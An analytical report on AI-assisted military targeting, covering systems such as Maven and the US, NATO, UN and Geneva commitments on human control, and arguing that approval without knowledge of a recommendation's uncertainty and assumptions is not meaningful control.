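# Human control over AI-assisted targeting: uncertainty, hidden assumptions and transparency

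## How AI takes part in targeting, and what has been promised about human control

Military targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and how, and check afterwards what the attack did. Staffs have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Since the late 2010s, several armed forces have also introduced artificial intelligence software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, links pieces of intelligence about a person or a building, and presents candidate targets to an officer in order of priority. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System among the examples, and adds that China is experimenting with such tools.

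Most of this software is decision support, meaning it informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Governments that use it tend to assure the public that a human makes the final decision to strike. How much that assurance is worth depends on what that person can know about the recommendation.

An AI system's targeting recommendation carries uncertainty, the extent to which it may fail to match the world, whether or not anyone has measured it. It also rests on assumptions, the things the system takes for granted when it interprets data. For instance, a program might treat a change of phone as a sign that someone belongs to an armed group. The recommendation may also suffer from bias, a systematic difference between the conditions engineers built the system for and those soldiers use it in, which makes the system err more in some cases than in others. Arthur Holland Michel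 argued in a 2024 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, that users must be able to gauge all three in each output they receive. He also observed that governments talk about bias but never about uncertainty or assumptions.

### One target, from sensor to strike

In a hypothetical case, a drone over a front line films a truck beside a warehouse, and the truck may be a missile launcher. Before anyone fires at it, a staff following American practice works through a fairly standard series of steps.

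The first step is detection, when something in the footage stands out from the background. The next is identification, which means judging what the object is (a launcher or a water tanker, say) and whose it is. If the truck still looks like an enemy launcher, an analyst or an officer nominates it as a target. A target nomination is a proposal, by a person or a system, to attack a particular person or object. Aircraft and munitions are limited, so the staff then ranks the truck against all the other nominated targets. In American air operations, this ranking produces the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List.

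The next step is choosing a weapon, which the US military calls "weaponeering". The choice depends on the target and the effect the commander wants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that a building may need one weapon if the aim is to put it out of use for a while and another if the aim is to destroy what is inside. Once a weapon has been chosen, the staff can produce a collateral damage estimate, a calculated forecast of civilian harm from the planned strike. The forecast depends on how far the blast reaches and who is likely to be within it. A military lawyer then reviews the plan. American commands have these lawyers, called judge advocates, on their staffs to advise the commander, who approves or refuses the strike and answers for it. Afterwards, analysts compare new imagery and reports with what the commander wanted to achieve, and their assessment helps determine the next list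 of targets.

Most of the later steps assume the identification is correct. The collateral damage estimate forecasts harm to people around the launcher, and even a careful estimate will not show that the launcher is actually a water tanker. The lawyer or the commander can reconsider what the truck is, but only if something in the file prompts them to. So an early mistake by an analyst or software can pass through several layers of conscientious review.

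The time available for targeting varies greatly. For deliberate targeting, in which a staff plans strikes in advance, the American air planning cycle takes 72 hours. Target development and nomination notionally run from 60 to 36 hours before the strikes, the matching of weapons and aircraft to targets from 48 to 18, and the drafting of the Air Tasking Order, which assigns every sortie in a 24-hour period, from 18 to 12. Dynamic targeting, which handles unplanned targets such as a launcher that may drive away in twenty minutes, is faster, but the air force reserves only a small number of aircraft for it. *Beyond Targeting* gives a first-hand account of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, losing patience with waiting three or four days to hit targets that the staff already knew about. That frustration explains much of the interest in AI. If software can shorten the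 deliberate cycle, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope, commanders will be able to treat many more targets as urgent, and the people who review them will have less time for each.

### Where Maven acts

Two kinds of software can be used in this process. A rule-based program, or "expert system", follows instructions that people wrote. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s contained such programs, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Anyone with access to the rules can read them and object to them. In machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down how to recognise a launcher, so the engineers have to test the model to find out how good it is. Both kinds of software contain assumptions,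 but in machine learning these lie in the choice of examples and labels, where they are harder to find.

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project, described its origins to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Its chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, was an intelligence officer infuriated by the record-keeping of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He put much of his effort into bypassing the intelligence bureaucracy and delivering AI directly to the people who run operations. The result was the Maven Smart System, a platform full of intelligence that operators use directly. Operators clearly get intelligence faster this way, but they may lose a sense of how reliable it is. An analyst who hands over a report can also explain how sure she is of it, and a platform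 that replaces her has to convey that some other way.

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tested Maven in August 2020 with disappointing results, but by 2022 the system had become central to the corps' targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 then did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares headcount in two very different settings and does not include either team's error rate. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space) held licences for it.

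Maven combines drone and satellite imagery, sensor and intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, and sometimes social media and military chat in one continuously updated store. It would use computer vision, machine learning applied to images, to mark and label the truck. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN article by Lyngaas, describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which potential targets moved from detection into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said that this had previously taken eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

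For an officer who directs artillery, a system of this type can list likely threats, suggest an order in which to engage them and propose the best-placed units to fire. Once a person approves, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery's own command software, and it later helps assess the result. Software therefore helps to detect, identify, nominate and rank targets, choose who fires, send the order and check the result. In the published accounts, a person gives the approval.

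AI support for targeting is uneven, though. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no comparable system that manages the whole air tasking cycle, where staffs have done much of the work on the prioritised target list in Excel and PowerPoint. They acknowledge that classification limits what outsiders can establish about current systems. They also see software errors as only one risk among several, since inconsistent spreadsheets can lead to collateral damage or fire on friendly troops. Comparisons between AI and existing methods should take those risks into account.

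Manson told Hendrix that Maven now uses language models alongside computer vision, and that one of them is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Lyngaas's sources said that such tools had sifted data during the war with Iran to flag potential targets for commanders. An officer can check a computer vision label on a truck by looking at the truck. If a language model condenses forty reports into a paragraph that points to a warehouse, checking it means going back to the forty reports, which is the reading the model is mainly used to avoid.

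### Decision support, autonomous weapons and "the loop"

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may therefore not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes every decision about what to hit, and an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. A decision support system may do nearly all of the analysis, but it does not fire weapons.

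Soldiers and diplomats classify these arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, no attack goes ahead until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is air defence against a salvo of missiles, because nobody could approve each interception in time. With a human out of the loop, no one intervenes after the system is activated. American policy uses similar categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets the operator stop an engagement, and other autonomous weapons don't have to.

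Under this classification, decision support always has a human in the loop, because nothing happens unless a person acts on the recommendation. The phrase is reassuring but not very informative, since it covers both an officer who spends an hour with the imagery and one who approves the twentieth item on a list because the previous nineteen looked fine. The stricter notion of "meaningful human control" is meant to distinguish these cases, but people disagree about what it requires.

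### The American promises

The most detailed American commitment is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in a commentary (hereafter CNAS (2023)) that the revision kept the phrase about human judgment, which had long been central to the American position at the United Nations.

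The Pentagon's directive also does not require a human in the loop. It allows weapons that select and engage targets with no further input from an operator, provided that three senior officials approve them before formal development and three do so before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships by attacking materiel, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Yet when Lyngaas asked about the rules for AI in war, a Pentagon official answered that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be a fair account of practice, but because the directive does not require it, a later administration could abandon the practice without changing the text.

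For decision support, the larger problem is the directive's scope. The directive excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to operators or prioritize selected targets, which sounds much like Maven. But Maven carries no munitions and passes its orders to other equipment. Whether it counts as part of a weapon system depends on a definition that the directive borrows from the Pentagon's dictionary, and a reasonable lawyer could argue it either way. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*, pointed out that it leaves out the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes abroad.

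If the directive did apply, it would require realistic testing, training in a system's "capabilities, and limitations", and technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". Its requirements for what operators see are narrower. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on system status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This would let an operator know whether the system is working, but not necessarily how likely it is that the truck is a launcher.

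The secretary of defense adopted the department's AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, and the directive reproduces them. They apply more broadly, to AI capabilities of every sort, including decision support. They call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for the department to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Here too, what the principles require depends mostly on what counts as "appropriate".

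In 2026, while American forces were using AI on a large scale against Iran, senior officials described human control more simply than the directive had. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X on 11 March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The same post praised AI tools for turning processes of hours or even days into seconds. At the end of April the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Both statements, unlike the directive, were plainly about decision support. They have no legal force of their own, and they cover who decides but not what information that person must have or how much time to consider it. As of May 2026, Lyngaas reported, the 2023 directive was still in effect, and the law placed no explicit limits on where in the process the military may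 use AI.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a different kind of commitment, one that a supplier wanted to impose on its customer. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits on the military use of Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. By May the two sides were in what Lyngaas called a messy legal battle. The dispute drew a lot of attention to human control, but even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have restricted target recommendation, because neither limit covers a model that suggests a target to an officer who then approves it. That is roughly what Claude was already doing.

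### Declarations among allies, and at the General Assembly

Other commitments apply to military AI in general, so they cover decision support without any dispute over definitions, but they are short and non-binding. In October 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The British Ministry of Defence followed in June 2022 with five of its own, including human responsibility for AI systems, an appropriate understanding of those systems and their outputs among the people concerned, and the mitigation of bias and harm. The British wording usefully covers outputs, but does not define what understanding an output involves.

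More than fifty states support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November, but it is not legally binding. It asks states to take steps against unintended bias and to train those who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand the systems' limitations and be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Of the texts that cover decision-support systems, this one most closely addresses the situation of an officer reviewing a list of targets.

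The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies to military AI systems and asks the secretary-general to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. As a General Assembly resolution, it is not binding, and it sets no standard for what information a system must give its user.

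### The Geneva talks

The best-known negotiations concern autonomous weapons alone. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

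The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, so it excludes decision support systems whose recommendations need a person's approval. For the weapons it covers, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target, on duration, area and the number of attacks, and a means of switching the weapon off in time. It also asks states to mitigate unintended bias and automation bias.

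The final week of negotiations, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, loosened some of these requirements. Under the December draft, states were to ensure, through testing and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. On 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegations that understanding is difficult to ensure and that the text would now ask only that these matters can be understood. In effect, the change moves the duty from the person who uses the weapon to the design of the weapon and its manuals, so a manual that nobody has read would satisfy it.

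"Human judgement and control" also became "control and human judgment". According to United Nations transcripts, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, and Türkiye said that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control of a weapon at every phase. The group adopted the result by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained about the deletion of important paragraphs and late changes from a few delegations, while Russia maintained that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control.

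The ICRC and campaigners had hoped for more. In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the July draft for requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. But it regretted that the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the passages on bias and explainability and to leave improvements for the negotiation of a treaty.

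That negotiation has not begun. The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 by giving the expert group a new two-year mandate to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible. Nearly 100 states wanted to commit to one immediately, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. As of December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the process that may produce one does not cover decision support.

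### Bias, but not the other two?

The table compares these commitments. Its last column shows whether each contains the word "uncertainty" or "assumption", and whether it deals with bias.

| Commitment | Date | Whom it binds | Covers decision support? | Uncertainty or assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Ethical Principles | February 2020 | Defense Department | Yes | Neither; bias only |
| NATO principles of responsible use | October 2021 | Member states, politically | Yes | Neither; bias only |
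| British AI principles | June 2022 | Ministry of Defence | Yes | Neither; bias only |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Defense Department | Only as part of a weapon system | Neither; bias only |
| Political Declaration | Revised November 2023 | No one legally; over fifty states endorse it | Yes | Neither; bias and automation bias |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI | December 2024 | No one legally | Yes | Sets no standard for outputs |
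| GGE on LAWS draft elements | December 2025; adopted with changes September 2026 | No one legally | No | Neither in the draft; bias and automation bias |
| Anthropic's two limits | Dispute of early 2026 | The customer, if it accepts them | No | Neither, and not bias |
| Admiral Cooper's statement | March 2026 | No one legally | Yes | Neither, and not bias |
| Secretary Hegseth's statement | April 2026 | No one legally | Yes | Neither, and not bias |

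Holland Michel's observation, taken literally, holds up well. Six of these texts set standards for building and using AI systems. All six deal with bias, but none contains either of the other two words.

A defender of the directive could fairly reply that counting words is a poor measure. The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, which addresses uncertainty, and its demand for transparent and auditable data sources would reveal at least some assumptions. The Geneva draft prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. These provisions are substantive, and a system that met them would be safer than one that did not.

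These promises, however, apply to the whole system, and mostly before anyone uses it. Testers establish that a model finds launchers well enough under certain conditions, reviewers sign a form, and trainers tell operators about the model's known weaknesses. An officer looking at a truck on the screen needs to know how far to trust this particular label, on this footage, in this weather, and what the software assumed in producing it. Even if tests show that a model is right nine times in ten, the officer cannot tell from them whether this label is correct. The focus on the whole system may also explain why governments find bias easier to talk about than uncertainty or assumptions. A ministry can promise to check its data sets for bias once, before deployment, and report that it has done so, but someone would have to convey the uncertainty and assumptions with every recommendation. As the texts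 stand, a commander could comply with all of them while approving strikes from a screen that shows a target, a rank and a button, but not the uncertainty or assumptions behind the recommendation.

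## What would make human control meaningful

To rule out uninformed approval, a promise of human control would need a standard for what approval involves. Since 2013, campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have debated such a standard under the name "meaningful human control". Roughly, this means enough control that an attack reflects human judgement and a person can answer for it. Most of them were thinking of autonomous weapons, but the conditions they proposed also apply to an officer reviewing a list of recommended targets.

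### From a slogan to a set of conditions

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while urging the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. According to *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026), Moyes wanted efforts at prohibition to centre on human control "over individual attacks". A general who approves a campaign plan has some control, but on Moyes's view that leaves open whether anyone controls a particular strike, such as one on a truck beside a warehouse.

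The NGO Article 36 at first said little about what meaningful human control would consist of. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, think this vagueness helped the idea spread. Governments could understand it without technical knowledge and endorse it without agreeing with one another. It also let diplomats move from arguing about which weapons count as autonomous to discussing how much control people should have over weapons in general.

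*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva talks, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise already covers decision support, because it describes a person who approves the use of force without really controlling it.

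Roff and Moyes then named four things that increase human control over any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out the goals and reasoning behind its output. The user should have accurate information about the outcome she wants, how the technology works and the setting in which it will operate. People should be able to act while their information is still current, and to intervene in time. Finally, the people involved and the organisations that built the system should know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

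They noted that predictability depends on the setting as well as the machine. A model that reliably finds launchers in open desert may do much worse in a market town full of trucks. They declined to say how much of each element is enough, because they thought that was a political decision.

Ten years later, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe much the same common ground among definitions in *Meaningful Human Command*: training and clear information, a means of intervening, thorough testing, and accountability throughout the system's life. They stress that the power to intervene is meaningful only if operators have time to understand incoming information before they must act on it.

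### What the system responds to, and whom it leads back to

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what control is, not just what increases it. They use the idea of "guidance control" from the debate on free will. On this view, a person has guidance control over an action when the process that produces it is her own and responds to reasons. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp lacks it, since no reason could have stopped him. They turn this idea into two conditions that engineers could design for.

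The tracking condition requires that a system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that investigators can always follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who is in a position to understand the system.

Suppose the officer wants to destroy the truck because it launches missiles. If it is really a water tanker, that reason no longer applies, and an arrangement that satisfies the tracking condition would not fire. The software alone might still fire, because it responds to shapes in the footage. Adding an officer helps only if she would decide differently when the truck is a tanker. If she would approve the strike either way, the decision depends on the label on the screen, whatever the truck really is.

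A failure of tracing is harder to notice, because investigators can find the person who gave the approval. But if she had no way of understanding what produced the label, she can tell them very little about why the strike took place.

### Against one formula for every weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that any single arrangement could secure human control over every weapon. They start from the idea that a human must catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, be someone a court could hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent, not an artefact, decides about life and death.

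Any single rule for human control will be too loose for some weapons or too strict for others. The Dutch government proposed a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for fixed targets that planners already know about. It does not work for Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars to destroy, because by then the enemy may have moved a mobile radar next to a school. A rule that allows no autonomy would ban Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets and shells and which hardly anyone objects to. Letting a person supervise and abort suits Iron Dome, but as offensive weapons get faster, the supervisor can no longer intervene in time.

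Their alternative is a set of if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets the level of human control, using five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
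| 2 | A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them | By exception, for targets that people settled during planning, or in places such as the high seas where there are no civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | By exception, for purely defensive systems that target objects |
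| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless the limits of place and time are so tight that the choice is really a person's |

States would have to agree on each exception together, and any weapon they had not discussed would fall under the default.

The levels can also describe decision support, which Amoroso and Tamburrini were not writing about. Software that presents a ranked list of nominations seems to belong at level 2, since it suggests targets and a person chooses among them, but choosing takes time. An officer who compares the candidates and seriously considers attacking none of them is working at level 2. An officer who uses the same software but starts at the top of the list and confirms each nomination in turn has dropped to level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want an international agreement before allowing this.

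### The argument that approval is not control

These accounts supply the parts of a four-step argument about people who approve recommendations.

1. Control over a strike requires being able to decide rightly when the system is wrong.
2. That ability requires knowing the uncertainties and assumptions that matter in the case at hand.
3. The people who approve strikes usually lack that knowledge.
4. So their approval is usually not control.

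The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The conclusion is also fairly narrow, since it does not imply that AI makes more mistakes than people do or that any particular strike was wrong.

An officer adds judgement to the process only if she is more likely to refuse mistaken nominations than sound ones. Suppose software nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are mistakes. An officer who approves everything is right 90 times, but only because the software was. If a second officer refuses 10 nominations at random to show independence, she stops on average one mistake and nine sound strikes. Nine of the 90 strikes that go ahead are then mistakes, so the error rate is still 10 per cent.

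Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher whose definition Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, defines control more exactly. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. By this definition, the officer controls whether the truck blows up, because it will if she approves the strike and won't if she refuses. She doesn't control whether a missile launcher blows up, because that also depends on what the truck is, which her order can't change. Yet if someone asked her why she approved the strike, she would say it was to destroy a missile launcher.

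Himmelreich does not demand certainty, since a commander may control only how probable an outcome is. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that she can claim even that much only if she has good grounds to think the real situation resembles her picture of it. According to the second premise, when that picture comes from software, she needs some idea of how often such labels are wrong in similar conditions and of what assumptions are built into the software. For instance, if it classifies any long vehicle under netting as a launcher, and local farmers put netting over their water tankers, she needs to know that.

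### Could the control lie elsewhere?

Several objections to the first premise hold that control does not depend on anyone catching errors at the moment of approval. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) attended targeting courses and war games and talked with more than fifty practitioners. She found that people negotiate and exercise control throughout NATO's six-phase targeting cycle. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the cycle begins. A joint force commander then turns their objectives into tasks, and staffs nominate and rank individual targets. People have already made most of the decisions by the time anyone releases a weapon, so it seems odd to expect the officer at the end to exercise control for everyone.

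Ekelhof is persuasive about where targeting happens. She says intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 per cent of it. If people exercise most of their control in that work, software that takes it over can remove much of that control without operating a weapon, so software in the early phases of targeting ought to worry people more. Ekelhof thinks the new technologies might increase human control, by giving people a better understanding of the battlefield, or might lead to an unacceptable loss of it.

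Guidance from higher command also cannot catch the error in the example, because the commander authorised attacks on launchers and nobody at any level decided to attack a water tanker. Roff and Moyes argue that the law of war expects those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions for each one. They hold that control at the strategic or operational level cannot replace control at the tactical level, because the higher the commander, the less she knows about the particular place and time.

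Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues extend this to machines. In their fictional example, a commander sends an unconscious soldier to a field hospital in a driverless vehicle, picks one of three routes, and orders the vehicle to report back if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle tries to report this, fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once contact returns.

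The appeal is clear, since waiting beside the tree might have killed the soldier, but the example transfers badly to attacks. The vehicle exceeded an explicit limit when it lost contact, and Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working properly. A weapon that did the same would attack something for which its commander had required approval. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines. An army gives a lieutenant latitude partly because he can see when an order no longer makes sense and will have to explain his actions later.

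Still, the upstream objection requires changing the first premise. The person who can decide correctly when the system is wrong could be an analyst with the power to stop the strike, rather than the person who presses the button. So the premise should require only that someone in the chain can catch the error in time, and anyone who says that control is exercised upstream should be able to name that person.

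Wood raises a different objection. His office thermostat, set to 72°F, adjusts the heating with nobody watching. If a colleague with a medical condition visits, Wood has a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Wood thinks the thermostat is plainly under his control even though it seems to fail the tracking condition, and that if he doesn't change the setting he has merely been forgetful. He argues that a soldier who limits an autonomous weapon in advance can likewise make it an extension of his own will, even if nobody can intervene once it is on its way.

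He is right that people can control a device and still use it badly, but his thermostat measures the temperature correctly. If a faulty sensor kept the office at 55°F while the display showed 72°F, he would not control the temperature, even if he had chosen the setting freely. An officer looking at a mislabelled truck lacks control for the same reason.

Limits set in advance work best where they leave little room for misreading, as on a stretch of open sea with only warships in it. Whoever sets them needs to know that this is the case, so she needs much the same knowledge as an approver, but earlier. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box that its operator designates. An earlier version worked only this way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that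 let a person select the target by laser.

Wood's argument gives little support to the view that approval amounts to control. He grants that an operator who has to press a button for weapons release may lack the understanding that control requires. He also distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which users offload it. Software that proposes targets looks closer to the second kind, because the officer did not intend to attack this truck until it appeared on the list.

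The most radical objection is that control matters less than people think. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, says people usually want a human in the loop for safety, precision, responsibility or dignity. Whether a human in the loop makes a system safer is an empirical question, and in some cases the human does not. Aegis, for example, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, too many for a sailor to confirm each in time. Davidovic also sees no significant moral difference between choosing one target and drawing a box and defining the targets within it, if the evidence is equally good.

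Davidovic could accept the four-step argument in full. She would conclude that armed forces should stop relying on approval to make AI safe, and should look for better ways to govern these systems or, in some cases, not use them. That position seems respectable, but governments have not taken it in public. A defence ministry that agreed with her would have to say that it relies on tested accuracy and show its tests.

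Average accuracy may not be enough to establish safety either. Amoroso and Tamburrini stress that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers have deliberately tricked image recognition programs into classifying a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. A program could make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still make some that any soldier would spot at once. If so, a soldier and a program together might do better than either alone, provided the soldier can see the image as well as the program's label for it.

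### How much does the person have to know?

The second premise, that an officer must understand a targeting model, may seem to ask for too much. Pilots rely on altimeters and doctors on blood tests without understanding the engineering, and we don't usually say that they have lost control.

She doesn't have to understand the model's internal numbers. An ordinary altimeter measures air pressure and converts it into height, assuming that the pressure at sea level matches a value the pilot has entered. If the aircraft flies into an area of lower pressure and the pilot doesn't change the setting, the aircraft will be lower than the instrument shows. Pilots may be hazy about the mechanism, but they learn early which assumption could kill them and what to do about it. The second premise requires the same kind of knowledge about a target recommendation.

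This is needed even when a system has a long record of accuracy, because trusting a system is different from controlling it. If it has been right 99 times in 100 over thousands of uses, it may be rational to act on its output. An airline passenger also has excellent reasons to trust the pilot, but does not control the plane.

A track record also supports trust only in cases like those that produced it. Missiles approaching a ship at sea will probably resemble earlier ones, so a person's approval may add very little. On a battlefield, the enemy uses decoys and camouflage to make the next case different. The record may be unreliable too, since a strike on the truck can destroy the evidence of what it was. The officer can rely on the record only if she knows that today's case is like those in it, and to know that she needs the knowledge the record was supposed to replace.

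People working without AI also take things for granted, and they get tired and frightened. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued early in the debate that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers, because programmers could leave out fear and anger. Long before Maven, commanders approved targets nominated by human analysts, usually without knowing everything the analysts had assumed, so if control requires that knowledge, perhaps no commander has ever had control over a strike.

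A commander who signed an analyst's target list in 2003 without reading it did not control those strikes, even though no AI was involved. But she could have questioned the analyst, and a worried analyst might have spoken up without being asked. An analyst's bad assumption affects the files he handles, while a model's affects every file it processes in every headquarters that uses it. Two officers who consult the same model therefore do not get independent opinions. Analysts may not make fewer mistakes than models, but a commander has ways of finding an analyst's mistakes that she may not have with a model's.

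### What would show that approvers lack this knowledge

The third premise is an empirical claim about officers and the interfaces they use, so it needs evidence. Some of that evidence would be simple to collect if armed forces allowed it: what the interface displays beside a nomination, how long approvers spend on each one, and whether approvers can say, when asked about a particular target, what the software relied on and how often such outputs are wrong.

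The share of wrong nominations that approvers stop is a more useful measure than the number of refusals. As the officer who refused at random illustrates, approvers can have a healthy refusal rate without exercising any judgement, and a low rate might only mean that the software is good. The share stopped is hard to measure in combat, because people may never learn which nominations were wrong. In an exercise, organisers could plant false nominations among the real ones and count how many of the false ones are approved.

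Good test results for the officer and the software as a team are not a substitute. Davidovic points out that developers test such systems with operators in place, and when the team performs badly they often change how the screen presents its data. In an example she invents, testers keep distrusting correct identifications whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the distracting information, and the team becomes more accurate because the testers agree with the software more often. But if a real school bus is later next to a target, the screen may no longer show it.

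### A checklist

Anyone who claims that a person controls an AI-assisted strike should be able to name that person, whether an approving officer, an analyst or the commander who set the limits. They should also be able to answer yes to five questions about that person.

1. Does she know how far this output may be wrong, and what the system took for granted in producing it? A general briefing on the software's weaknesses is not enough.
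2. Does she have time to use that knowledge? The time has to cover the whole queue, since a minute for each target may be plenty for five targets and hopeless for two hundred.
3. Can she refuse, and does refusing cost her no more than approving? If a refusal requires a written justification and an approval requires a click, her authority exists mainly on paper.
4. Does she have a source of information that does not depend on the system? This could be the raw footage, another sensor, or an analyst who has not seen the label. Without one, extra time only lets her look at the same recommendation for longer. Roff and Moyes do not list this condition separately, but it is hard to see how anyone could recognise the system's mistakes from the system's own output.
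5. Will someone ask her afterwards to explain the decision, and could she do it? Legal liability is a further matter. The test here is whether she could give reasons of her own for thinking that the truck was a launcher, beyond the fact that the screen had labelled it as one.

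## Uncertainty, and what a confidence score does and does not say

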